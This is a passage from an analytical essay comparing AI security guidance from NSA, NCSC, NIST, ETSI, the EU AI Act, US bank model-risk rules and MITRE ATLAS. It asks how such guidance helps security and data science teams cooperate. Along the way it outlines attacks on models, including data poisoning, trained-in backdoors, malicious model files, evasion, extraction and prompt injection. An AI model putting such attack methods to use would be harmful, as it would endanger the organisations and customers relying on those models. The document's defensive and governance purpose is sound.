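The later joint guidance is closer to a data scientist's daily work. On 22 May 2025, NSA (2025) and its partners released *AI Data Security*, a guidance sheet on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), counts ten recommendations in it, mainly for government agencies and companies that operate critical infrastructure. They include recording where data came from and using digital signatures to confirm approved changes.

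The sheet covers flawed data from suppliers, deliberate poisoning, and drift, which is a change over time in the data a model receives. Data scientists already watch for drift because it makes models less accurate. The bank's team might notice that payment patterns had shifted and retrain the fraud model. The security team could use the same monitoring to investigate whether customers had changed their habits or someone had tampered with the records.

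In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre released guidance on the AI supply chain, meaning the data, models, software, hardware and services that an organisation gets from others. It expanded this guidance in March 2026 with seven partners, including the NSA. The Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes, among them new sections on quarantining data and testing a model's performance. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the partners, also publishes the full text under the same title.

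Quarantine means storing outside data on isolated systems and scanning it before moving it to the company's own systems. The agencies recommend automated scans for malicious content and poisoning, but they acknowledge that poisoning can be hard to detect in large, complex datasets, so a clean scan doesn't prove that the data is safe.

The advice on saved models is even more practical. Developers share models as files, and some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker can hide malicious code in a useful-looking model and post it on a sharing site. A data scientist can avoid running that code by choosing a format that stores only the model's numbers, or a loading option that ignores everything else. According to NCSC-NZ, these methods rarely have significant disadvantages. However, they don't remove a backdoor that an attacker has trained into the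 numbers.

The guidance is less convincing about the threat. Its case studies mention 2025 research in which "several organisations" had been victims of data poisoning, but do not include the organisations' names, their number or the damage done. Another case, also anonymous, is more concrete. In 2024, an attacker compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software. A sceptical data scientist would probably find this case more persuasive because it describes a familiar action and a definite result.

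### The British code and the European standard

In January 2025, the UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Its 13 principles distinguish between what an organisation "shall" do to comply and what it "should" do. The code divides duties among developers, who create or adapt models; system operators, who put them into use; and data custodians, who control the data's permissions and integrity. A bank that builds and runs its own fraud model has all three roles.

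The code improves on the 2023 *Guidelines* in two ways that matter to data scientists. It requires AI security training suited to each employee's role, so a general course on passwords and phishing wouldn't be enough. It also requires developers to include the data custodian in discussions about what data the system needs, if the custodian works in their organisation. This could help in companies like those Mink and colleagues described, where some data scientists didn't know how their data had been collected or secured. The code also requires threat modelling that covers attacks such as poisoning, and a security assessment before a developer releases a model.

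The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It then developed the specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which national standards bodies approved and ETSI announced in January 2026. The standard remains close to the British code, but customers across Europe now have a common standard to write into contracts.

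### NIST's unfinished documents

NIST is still working on two sets of voluntary guidelines. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), usually called the Cyber AI Profile, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November 2026, the profile's project page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

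The draft covers the security of AI systems and the use of AI by both defenders and attackers. It's organised by security outcome rather than by job. The law firm Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) cites one recommendation that "relevant teams" understand which business results depend on AI and can respond when AI systems make mistakes. A data scientist can't tell from this whether their team counts as relevant.

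The second project will cover daily work in more detail. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls, which are safeguards such as access limits and logging. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline for the first overlay, on predictive AI. Its two example uses are forecasting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. Later volumes are to cover generative AI, AI developers and AI agents.

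Several of the sample controls would affect a data science team directly:

- Each training pipeline gets its own account, which can reach only the datasets and computing power it needs.
- Developers keep their account of the threats up to date from development to deployment, and track weaknesses in the model, the data and the tools.
- The organisation sets quality measures, which can include resistance to known attacks, and isn't expected to deploy a model that fails them.
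- Someone analyses the effect of configuration changes, including changes to machine learning libraries, on security, privacy and the model's behaviour.

The third of these would treat security like accuracy, because a model would have to pass tests of both before launch. The fourth could become a burden if the company applied it to every package a data scientist tries. NIST also lists separate test environments as a possible control. The company could let data scientists experiment freely there and analyse only the packages the team wants to put into use.

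NIST planned to publish the first draft overlay by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed nothing newer than the January outline. The page's title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells US government departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST has not changed its earlier documents, so the project now appears under two names.

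On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft of a new edition of the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, and it will take comments until 18 December. The draft has more on attacks against AI agents. It explains attacks and defences but doesn't assign duties to a team.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must ensure that these systems can resist outsiders who try to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their measures must address poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to fool the model, and attacks on confidential information. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is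 higher.

A company is a provider if it develops an AI system and sells it or uses it under its own name, so an internal data science team can make its employer a provider under the Act. Whether the system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The high-risk list includes models used to assess a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. So the bank's credit model would normally fall under Article 15 and its card fraud model wouldn't, even though criminals have a stronger motive to attack the fraud model.

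Article 15 doesn't yet apply to these systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the article's duties. For systems listed by purpose, such as those for credit and recruitment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

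The postponement gives data scientists more time, but Article 15 doesn't specify how accurate or robust a model has to be. It requires an appropriate level of both, although adversarial training often reduces accuracy while improving robustness. Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards meant to fill in such details. ETSI did not write EN 304 223 for that purpose, so a company can't assume that following it will satisfy Article 15.

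### The documents compared

| Issuer and document | Date | Force | Readers addressed | Main request to data scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA, *Guidelines* | November 2023 | Advice | Providers of AI systems, with data scientists named among the readers | Know the threats and help risk owners decide |
| NSA, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | April 2024 | Advice | Organisations running AI that others developed | Voice concerns, and supply a threat model if they are the developer |
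| UK government, *Code of Practice* | January 2025 | Advice | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Model threats and have the model's security assessed before release |
| NSA, *AI Data Security* | May 2025 | Advice | Mainly government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure | Record where data came from and protect it from changes |
| ETSI, TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | April 2025 and January 2026 | Standard | Much the same as the UK code | Much the same as the UK code |
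| Australian Cyber Security Centre, supply chain guidance | October 2025, expanded March 2026 | Advice | Organisations and staff that develop or deploy AI | Quarantine outside data and use safe file formats |
| NIST, Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 | Preliminary draft of voluntary guidelines | Organisations that use or develop AI | None specific to data scientists |
| NIST, control overlays | January 2026 | Outline of voluntary guidelines | Organisations that already have a security programme | Keep threats under review and meet security measures before deployment |
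| European Union, AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Law | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None directly, but the provider needs their help to make the model accurate and resistant to attack |

### Requests that are specific enough to act on

A data scientist can act on a request without further instructions if it's clear what to do, when to do it and how to tell that it's finished. The advice on file formats is clear on all three. The bank could also make the safe format a secure default, a setting people get without choosing it. Its security team could configure the shared software to refuse files that contain program code. Data scientists then wouldn't have to remember the rule, but they would need a way to ask for an exception.

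NCSC and CISA also ask developers to calculate hashes for models and datasets as soon as training ends, and to share them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, so anyone who later uses the file can check that it's the original. A few lines in the training pipeline can calculate the hashes automatically, with no effect on accuracy. Like a digital signature, a hash won't reveal poisoning that happened before it was created.

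The guidance on documentation is nearly as clear. NCSC and CISA say it should include the sources of the training data, the model's intended purpose, limits and possible failures, and how often someone should review the model. Data scientists have their own reasons to write this down, since it would help a new colleague take over the project and could prevent data losses like those Sambasivan and colleagues described.

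The guidance on testing is harder to act on. NCSC and CISA want "appropriate and effective" security evaluation before release and list free tools for attacking a model, such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The bank's team could start with these tools, but the agencies set no pass mark, and neither do NSA, NIST or the EU. If 5% of test attacks on the fraud model succeed, the team can't use any of these documents to determine whether to release it.

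The omission is reasonable because the right limit depends on the threat to each model, as Raff and colleagues' calculation showed. The agencies repeatedly tell organisations to adapt the measures to their own threats. But if nobody at the bank sets a limit, the data scientists and the security team are likely to argue about each result. They should agree on a limit before the test, and the risk owner should approve it.

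NSA's request for a collaborative culture needs the most added detail before anyone can follow it. A bank might, for example, require a data scientist and a member of the security team to discuss each new model before the data science team chooses the model's data. It might also require a named manager to answer any written concern within two weeks. Staff could then tell whether the bank was following these rules.

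### Overlaps and contradictions

The documents overlap a good deal. NSA built its 2024 advice on two sections of the 2023 *Guidelines*, and several principles in the British code have the same or nearly the same titles as sections of the *Guidelines*. NCSC and CISA, NSA, the UK government and NIST all ask for a threat model, so the bank shouldn't ask its data scientists for a separate one for each document. One threat model, with a record of the data sources, file hashes and test results, would cover much of what these organizations want from the team.

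Some of the advice is inconsistent, however, most clearly on adversarial training. The 2023 *Guidelines* present it as an option to weigh against other requirements, while NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend it and add that it can improve a model's overall performance. But in Bunzel's comparisons, the defended models were less accurate on average. Security managers should present the likely loss of accuracy as part of the request, because repeating the agencies' claim about performance to a well-read data scientist may damage their credibility.

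Another difficulty is how much a model should explain. The supply chain guidance favours models whose answers can be explained, partly because this makes tampering easier to notice. NSA, however, wants a model's interface to return only what the task requires, because extra detail can help an attacker reconstruct confidential data. The bank can satisfy both by giving full explanations to its own staff and much shorter ones to outsiders. But a customer whose payment the bank has blocked may want to know why, and an honest answer could also help a fraudster.

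The NSA's advice on keeping and deleting models also needs interpretation. The agency advises organisations to archive an encrypted copy of every release, so that they can return to a safe version after an attack, and to irretrievably delete components such as training and validation models after any process that exposes them. Presumably the first rule is for finished models and the second for temporary ones, but data scientists often return to an earlier version to find out why results changed. Security and data science teams need to agree which versions to keep before someone sets up automatic deletion.

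Frequent retraining may cause the most trouble. NSA wants a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security whenever an organisation adopts a new version of a model. Some of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed retrained their models as often as every hour, which leaves no time for people to run a long attack test. NCSC and CISA are more flexible and want providers to treat major updates like new versions. A team that retrains hourly could run a short automatic test each time and save the full evaluation for a new data source, a new type of model or a sudden change in the results.

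## The view that guidance gives security teams a mandate

Suppose the bank's security manager asks for an attack test before the fraud model goes live, and the head of data science refuses. They have equal rank, so the refusal stands unless someone more senior intervenes. On the mandate view, outside guidance strengthens the security manager's position. The manager can point out that NCSC and CISA recommend security testing before release, and that the bank may have to explain to a customer, an auditor or a supervisor why it skipped the test. The head of data science can still refuse, but has to defend the refusal to other people.

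Guidance could give security teams a mandate because its author has no stake in the bank's internal disputes, because it gives senior managers a benchmark for spending, because following it leaves a record that protects people later, or because someone with power over the bank insists on it. The evidence is strongest for the last reason.

### Why organisations adopt outside rules

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, described three pressures that make organisations in the same field so similar. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organisation depends on, and from its need to look legitimate. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who don't know what works tend to copy other organisations. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn similar standards and take them from one employer to the next.

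All three pressures could lead a bank to adopt AI security guidance. The EU AI Act applies coercive pressure. Mimetic pressure might lead a manager who doesn't know how to prevent poisoning to follow NIST because other banks do. Normative pressure probably works better on the security team than on the data scientists, for whom the same document may have almost no professional authority. Security staff learn about NIST's frameworks in their training and from colleagues elsewhere, while data scientists learn from different courses and papers.

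DiMaggio and Powell proposed hypotheses about these pressures but did not test them in the article. They also expected organisations to adopt common practices without evidence that the practices improved performance. This is a problem for the mandate view because a document can spread widely without making any model safer. John Meyer and Brian Rowan had already argued in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977) that organisations under such pressure build gaps between their formal structure and their actual work. For example, the bank could require a threat model for every project even though its data science team has never read one.

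### An author outside the dispute

When a security manager asks for a delay, data scientists may suspect the manager mainly wants to avoid blame. It is harder to suspect NCSC of this, because it gains nothing from delaying one bank's launch. Guidance from outside could especially help CISOs who have little standing of their own, like those Ashenden and Sasse interviewed. It can also make disagreements less personal, because the two teams can argue about a published recommendation instead of each other's motives.

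But NCSC and CISA are security agencies, so a data scientist may regard them as the security team's natural allies. Much of their advice also leaves the decision to the organisation. If a security manager claims that the *Guidelines* require adversarial training, a data scientist can find out in a few minutes that they don't. Mink and colleagues did not test whether practitioners take a request more seriously when an official document supports it, so this part of the case rests mostly on reasoning.

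### A benchmark for priorities and budgets

There is more evidence that frameworks help security chiefs persuade their superiors. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them CISOs and most at large organisations. Thirty-one worked for organisations in the United States.

These executives used frameworks to find gaps in their security, rank the risks and explain their plans to non-technical people. One said senior leaders wanted the strategy "in words, in projects, and in dollars that make sense to them". A retail CISO said that before he used a framework, all the products he asked for sounded the same to senior leaders. The framework helped him show how each request would change the risk and what it would cost. After a well-known breach at another large retailer, managers were willing to spend a lot but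 wanted a plan first. The new CISO satisfied them with a framework he had built from guidelines by NIST and ISO, the international standards organisation.

When Moore and colleagues asked executives how they set priorities, the two most common answers were industry best practices and frameworks. "What peers are doing" came last of the ten options. That low ranking is weak evidence against mimetic pressure, because industry best practice is largely what other companies do. One CISO at a financial firm did resist copying. His managers wanted biometric logins because everyone else seemed to be getting them, but he refused because they would not stop the attacks he was worried about.

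Twenty-two executives judged whether their own firm spent enough. All ten who considered spending about right had a framework, compared with eight of the 12 who considered it too low. If frameworks made no difference, the four firms without one would all be in the "too low" group about 7% of the time, so this could easily be chance. A framework might also make executives feel that spending is adequate without changing how much the firm spends.

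Another explanation for the growing budgets is fear of breaches. Eighty-eight percent of participants reported an increase, and most of those who explained their managers' support mentioned recent breaches at other companies. One CISO said he had never seen a request for money turned down, which he attributed to the "hype". A framework may have helped executives decide how to spend money that frightened boards were already offering. Some boards objected to the plans, often because they doubted the security team could find enough people to carry them out.

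Moore and colleagues also used "framework" for almost any consistent way of assessing risk, including methods that firms had invented themselves. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having an orderly plan rather than from outside guidance. At one organisation, the security team often ignored the ten risks its framework ranked highest and worked on the eleventh, which the team considered the most important. In such cases the framework serves more to justify the team's work than to guide it. *A Large-Scale Firm Level Cybersecurity Posture Dataset* (2024) cites these interviews and adds that frameworks can help firms choose what to buy but not set an appropriate budget.

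IBM sponsored the study and recruited most of the participants, who described their own success. More importantly for the dispute at the bank, they mostly talked about persuading senior leaders. A larger budget could pay for an attack test, but it wouldn't oblige the data scientists to help with it. The closest example of influence over other teams came from a government CISO, whose colleague graded each division on 20 security measures, such as how quickly it installed patches. When executives saw the grades at meetings, the divisions began competing for better ones. The bank could publish similar grades for its models, but this would also tempt teams to work only on what the grades measured.

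### A record that protects whoever follows it

After an attack, people ask whether the company took reasonable precautions. A company that followed recognised guidance can cite it in response, and sometimes gains legal protection. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate security controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A security manager in Ohio can therefore tell the company's lawyers that following the framework reduces the risk of losing a lawsuit as well as the risk of a breach.

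This protection may not help with attacks on models. If criminals get fraudulent payments past the bank's model, the bank loses money but may not lose any data. An extraction attack that reveals customers' records looks more like a breach, though a court might have to decide whether it counts as one. Choi also describes hopes that NIST's standards could provide a simple test of whether a software maker took reasonable care, and calls this a "quick-fix solution".

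Records can protect employees too. Suppose the security manager recommends an attack test, citing the *Guidelines*, and the manager responsible for the risk refuses in writing. If an attack follows, the record shows who raised the problem and who accepted the risk. A data scientist who followed an agreed procedure can also show that a weak model was not the result of carelessness. Unlike a larger security budget, this protection gives data scientists their own reason to cooperate.

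But the same record can count against the bank. A test report that lists a weakness nobody repaired proves the bank knew about it, so a nervous manager may decide it's safer not to test. The bank could reduce this temptation by requiring a decision on every weakness, even if the decision is to accept it.

### What compliance requirements taught practitioners

The interviews by Mink and colleagues show that outside requirements can change what data scientists learn. No one can follow all the new research in machine learning, and one research scientist said that what he came across sometimes seemed like a coincidence. Participants often chose what to learn based on what a project, employer or degree required. Several had learned about security only through compliance training.

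Besides general company training, a few participants had taken specialised courses, such as CompTIA Security+ (a general IT security certificate) or courses for banking accreditation. Like the engineer at the data science contractor, they often took these courses because a client or government agency expected it, and they prioritised them when the business depended on them.

None of these courses covered attacks on models, so the requirements changed how people spent their time without teaching them to protect a model. Participants also doubted that clients or managers would start asking for this protection, because they thought both groups knew or cared little about such attacks. If they were right, customer pressure can't fix the omission unless someone better informed helps.

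Published guidance could provide that help. A customer can now write the European standard EN 304 223 into a contract without knowing what poisoning is, which would give the supplier's data scientists a commercial reason to learn about it. This is perhaps the best argument for the mandate view, but the interviews took place before the standard existed. They also show only that people took courses, not that they built safer models.

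### Effective challenge in US banks

Banking has the clearest example of an outside document that gave one group of employees authority over another's models. In April 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the harm that follows when a bank bases decisions on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017.

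The guiding principle in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is "effective challenge". Objective, informed people should examine a model critically, identify its limits and get the bank to make changes. The supervisors wanted these people to have three things:

- Incentives to be critical. The people who check a model should generally not be the ones who build or use it, and their pay and performance reviews can depend on the quality of their checks.
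- Competence. They need modelling skills and a good knowledge of the business that uses the model.
- Influence. They need formal authority, enough stature in the bank and support from senior management, so that somebody acts on what they find.

Most of this work falls to validators, the staff who check whether a model works as intended. The supervisors wanted them to have "explicit authority to challenge developers and users" and to report problems to more senior people. If validators found a serious deficiency, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or use it only under very tight constraints, until someone fixed the deficiency. If nobody could, the bank was to reject the model. Validation was to continue after launch, with a review at least once a year.

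At the bank, this would put a validator in a much better position than the security manager. She wouldn't need to persuade the head of data science that she has a right to question the fraud model, because the supervisors expect her to question it. If the head of data science overruled her, the bank's examiners might ask why. The supervisors also suggested a practical way to recognize influence, which is to look for a pattern of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. A security team could similarly count how many models changed after its reviews.

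Supervision made this stronger than voluntary advice because examiners checked whether banks complied. According to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), supervisors as well as banks were to use the guidance in assessing how a bank managed model risk. Examiners can ask for validation reports, speak to the staff who wrote them and come back later to see whether the bank fixed the problems. Nobody from NCSC visits a company to see whether it followed the *Guidelines*. A bank also can't simply refuse supervision the way it can turn down a contract with a demanding customer.

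The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) confirms that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the earlier guidance. That is evidence of the guidance's reach, but not of how often validators won arguments with a model's developers.

SR 11-7 also concerns errors and misuse, not attackers, but some of its tests are close to security tests. It calls for banks to make small changes to a model's inputs and check whether the output changes unexpectedly. In an evasion attack, the attacker often makes the same kind of small change but looks for the one that does the most damage. The bank's security staff could show the validators how to look for that change too.

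This arrangement would probably work better than giving the security team the same authority. Many security staff lack the modelling skills that effective challenge requires, and they have an incentive to refuse releases. Data scientists could fairly object on both grounds, but they would find it harder to dismiss a validator who understands models and has no stake in the outcome.

### The weaker guidance of 2026

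On 17 April 2026, the three supervisors replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the old title and the principle of effective challenge but is less demanding in several ways.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All banks under the two supervisors, with less expected of those that use few or simple models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
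| People who challenge a model | Need incentives, competence and influence, and validators have explicit authority over developers and users | Need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes |
| Validation before first use | Expected, with limits on use if it isn't feasible | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify using the model first, with suitable controls |
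| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Result of not following it | Supervisors use the guidance to assess the bank | No criticism for this alone, but supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The change in the fifth row matters most to the mandate argument. A validator can no longer say that examiners will criticise the bank just for ignoring the guidance. This principle wasn't entirely new, since the supervisors cite existing rules for it, but they now state it in the introduction, where every head of data science can read it. A validator can still argue that a badly managed model might amount to an unsafe practice, but that is harder to prove than a departure from written guidance. The new version is therefore closer to voluntary advice than the old one.

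Banks don't have to dismantle their validation teams, and validators may keep much of the authority they gained over 15 years. But that authority would then depend on custom and on senior managers, who could withdraw their support to speed up releases.

The guidance still covers the bank's card fraud model, because it applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. It does not cover an AI assistant that reads staff e-mail, although prompt injection makes the assistant easier to attack than the fraud model. The supervisors consider generative and agentic AI too new and fast-changing for this guidance and want banks to choose suitable controls themselves. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI on their own. The guidance therefore gives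 the security team the least support where data scientists and other staff are adopting new tools fastest.

### Flaws that remain under full compliance

Even a strong mandate only gets people to do what the document requires. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what would happen if an organisation followed a standard perfectly and did nothing more. Six researchers checked three US standards, covering federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, for instructions that could leave an organisation insecure, and found 148 problems.

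The researchers then showed 49 of these to four compliance experts, who confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. The result is more convincing because the experts worked with the standards and had reason to defend them. But the researchers had deliberately included many of the most serious problems in the sample, so the proportion confirmed doesn't necessarily apply to all 148.

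Several of the problems could easily occur in a data science team. The tax standard included instructions for restoring a system from a backup after an attack, but didn't require staff to check whether the attacker had also tampered with the backup. A bank could make the same mistake by restoring an old copy of its fraud model without checking the file's hash. The tax standard also required a review after any "significant change" but didn't define the term, so a team could avoid reviews by calling every change insignificant. Data scientists could do this each time they retrained a model. The rule didn't specify a reviewer either, and Stevens and colleagues point out that a review by a recruiter with no security training would have satisfied it.

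The payment card standard covered only the part of the network that held card data. An organisation could pass its audit with no security controls anywhere else, although an attacker might get in through a neighbouring system. One rule in the tax standard weakened security by forcing people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down.

Organisations are supposed to use such standards with judgement, but all four experts had seen auditors treat them as line-by-line checklists. Preparing for one tax audit occupied New York City's compliance team and several technicians for about four months. The audits also sometimes missed danger. Auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the payment card standard in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November.

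Some of the executives Moore and colleagues interviewed had seen the same thing. One government CISO described a yearly audit that began in January and produced its report in November. He then had to write plans to correct the weaknesses, and by late January the inspectors were asking about his progress. Another official wanted to "get away from creating books that say we are safe". In private companies, compliance was the most reliable way to get a project funded, but the most effective CISOs tended not to rely on it. One said he always tried to make the compliance argument last, because managers who hear it first ask for the minimum needed to comply.

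Stevens and colleagues did not compare organisations that followed the standards with similar ones that didn't, so they can't show that compliance makes organisations less secure overall. They assumed that organisations did only what the standards required, but many do more. New York's security staff, for example, had a board that reviewed every request to change a system, and those reviews dealt with several of the problems. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organisations that add their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes. The 2020 study used standards unrelated to AI, in versions that are now about ten years old.

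Stevens and colleagues' suggestions for better wording would still help a bank that turns AI guidance into internal rules. They want each requirement to name the person responsible and set either a regular interval or an event that starts a deadline. "Models shall be tested regularly for security" meets neither condition. The bank could write instead that a named validator and a member of the security team must test the fraud model before launch, and again within ten working days whenever the data science team adds a new source of data. A data scientist couldn't satisfy this rule with a form alone, although a validator in a hurry could still test the model with an attack that was certain to fail.

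## The view that guidance gives both teams a common language

Suppose the bank's security manager reports that the fraud model is "vulnerable to evasion". A security analyst would read this as a fault that somebody has to fix. A data scientist might answer that every model gets some payments wrong, and that the report includes no estimate of how many more an attacker could get through. The two may agree, but they can't tell until one of them restates the problem in the other's terms.

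On the common-language view, good guidance describes an attack so that the security team can watch for it and the data science team can test for it. Data scientists then cooperate because they recognise a problem with their own model, whether or not the guidance gives anyone authority over them. Most of the evidence for this view comes from other settings, including a zoological museum and a city government.

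### Cooperation without agreement

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how people with very different aims worked together at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to explain how the environment affects evolution. He depended on people who did not have to understand his theories: amateur collectors, who enjoyed camping trips and wanted to preserve Californian nature, and trappers and farmers, who mostly wanted money.

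Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary object" for something that several groups can each adapt to their own purposes while still recognising it as the same thing. Their examples include maps of California. The collectors' maps showed campsites, trails and good places to collect, while the biologists' maps showed shaded "life zones". Both kinds had the same outline, so the biologists could place a specimen caught near a trail in one of their life zones.

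The museum also gave collectors a standard form to fill in for each animal. The instructions covered how to preserve the animal and record where and when they caught it, but left out the theory. They had to be precise enough for the biologists and simple enough for collectors busy camping in the wilderness. AI guidance could work similarly. A data scientist can record where a dataset came from without believing that anyone will poison it, and the security team can use the record.

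Star and Griesemer concluded that people can cooperate without consensus, which would help the bank. But many of the museum's participants shared the goal of preserving California's nature, and the collectors could go on enjoying their hobby, whereas a data scientist who accepts a less accurate model gives up something valuable. Grinnell could also withhold money and scientific recognition from people whose specimens fell short of his standards, so clarity was not the only reason the forms worked. Star and Griesemer call their account suggestive rather than conclusive, and it covers the director and the founder in more detail than the collectors.

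### A catalogue in the security team's format

In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with 11 partners, including IBM, Bosch and the University of Toronto. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) justifies the project partly by noting that the organisations Kumar and colleagues visited wanted guidance.

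The partners copied the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATT&CK is a table in which each tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into the network, and the techniques under it are ways to achieve that goal. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2020 survey which found that more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security work. Security analysts therefore didn't have to learn a new system, and MITRE (2020) offered them a short primer on how people attack models.

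All of this mainly helped the security team. Microsoft named security analysts as the primary audience and wrote that "securing ML systems is an infosec problem", meaning one for information security staff. A data scientist who already believed this could take it as confirmation. MITRE promised "a common language or taxonomy", but to improve communication between organisations rather than between teams within one. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) was more hopeful and described the matrix as accessible to machine learning engineers who knew little about security.

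The matrix can still connect events that the two teams would otherwise treat separately. Microsoft had found that attackers who steal a model often go on to evade it. A security analyst might record the theft as a loss of confidential property, while a data scientist would see the evasion as a fall in accuracy. Because the matrix is arranged by the attacker's aims, the two teams can record both events as steps in one attack.

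Its sponsors also had some sympathy with sceptical data scientists. In MITRE's interview about the launch, Charles Clancy, the general manager of MITRE Labs, said that people often overstate the risks of AI and that attackers don't typically start with it. He cited a saying in the power industry that the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries are squirrels. A security manager might reasonably begin with these remarks when introducing the catalogue to a doubtful colleague.

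In spring 2021, the partners released a second version under the name MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). According to Eidson in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, MITRE wanted a stronger name to encourage adoption. The intended audience later grew. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) lists AI developers alongside security analysts, although it also quotes Microsoft praising ATLAS as a "Rosetta Stone for security professionals".

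### What ATLAS covers now

The number of techniques in ATLAS has more than tripled since its launch. In the table below, the 2021 figures come from MITRE's release notes (2021), and the 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). For 2026, the numbers of tactics and techniques come from *What is MITRE ATLAS?* by the security company Expel, and the number of case studies comes from the training company EC-Council, whose count may be for a slightly different release.

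| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 57 |

Recent additions cover language models and AI agents. A project with 16 companies, five of them banks, produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, so CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* advises users to cite which release they are using. The bank's two teams should do the same so that they don't argue from different versions.

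Data scientists will find some of the catalogue familiar. One tactic, AI Model Access, covers the levels of access an attacker can have to a model, from sending it queries to holding a full copy. Another, AI Attack Staging, covers preparations such as training a stand-in model and using it to develop an evasion attack. Data scientists, who are usually the ones being taught in security training, could explain both tactics to a security analyst.

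Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded each technique by the evidence for its use. The grade "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A data scientist who considers an attack purely academic can check whether MITRE's grade supports that opinion. But the bank can't learn from the grade whether the attack would work on its own model, or how often criminals try it.

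People can also use the same term to mean different things. MITRE's fact sheet uses "adversarial attack" for what is evidently the Chinese facial recognition fraud that Raff and colleagues examined. A data scientist might reserve the term for inputs calculated to fool a model, and would then object to the example before considering the risk.

No project needs all 101 techniques, so someone has to pick the few that matter and explain them. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) says, based only on the consultancy's own experience, that without a shared vocabulary, security risks often go unnoticed or become a checkbox exercise. The growing number of entries and contributors shows that security specialists value ATLAS, but it doesn't show that data scientists have changed any models because of it.

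### Threat modelling in New York

A threat model applies a catalogue's list of possible attacks to a particular system. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when the researchers taught threat modelling to staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Twenty-five employees, 37% of the workforce, completed the study in 2017. None had applied a threat modelling method before.

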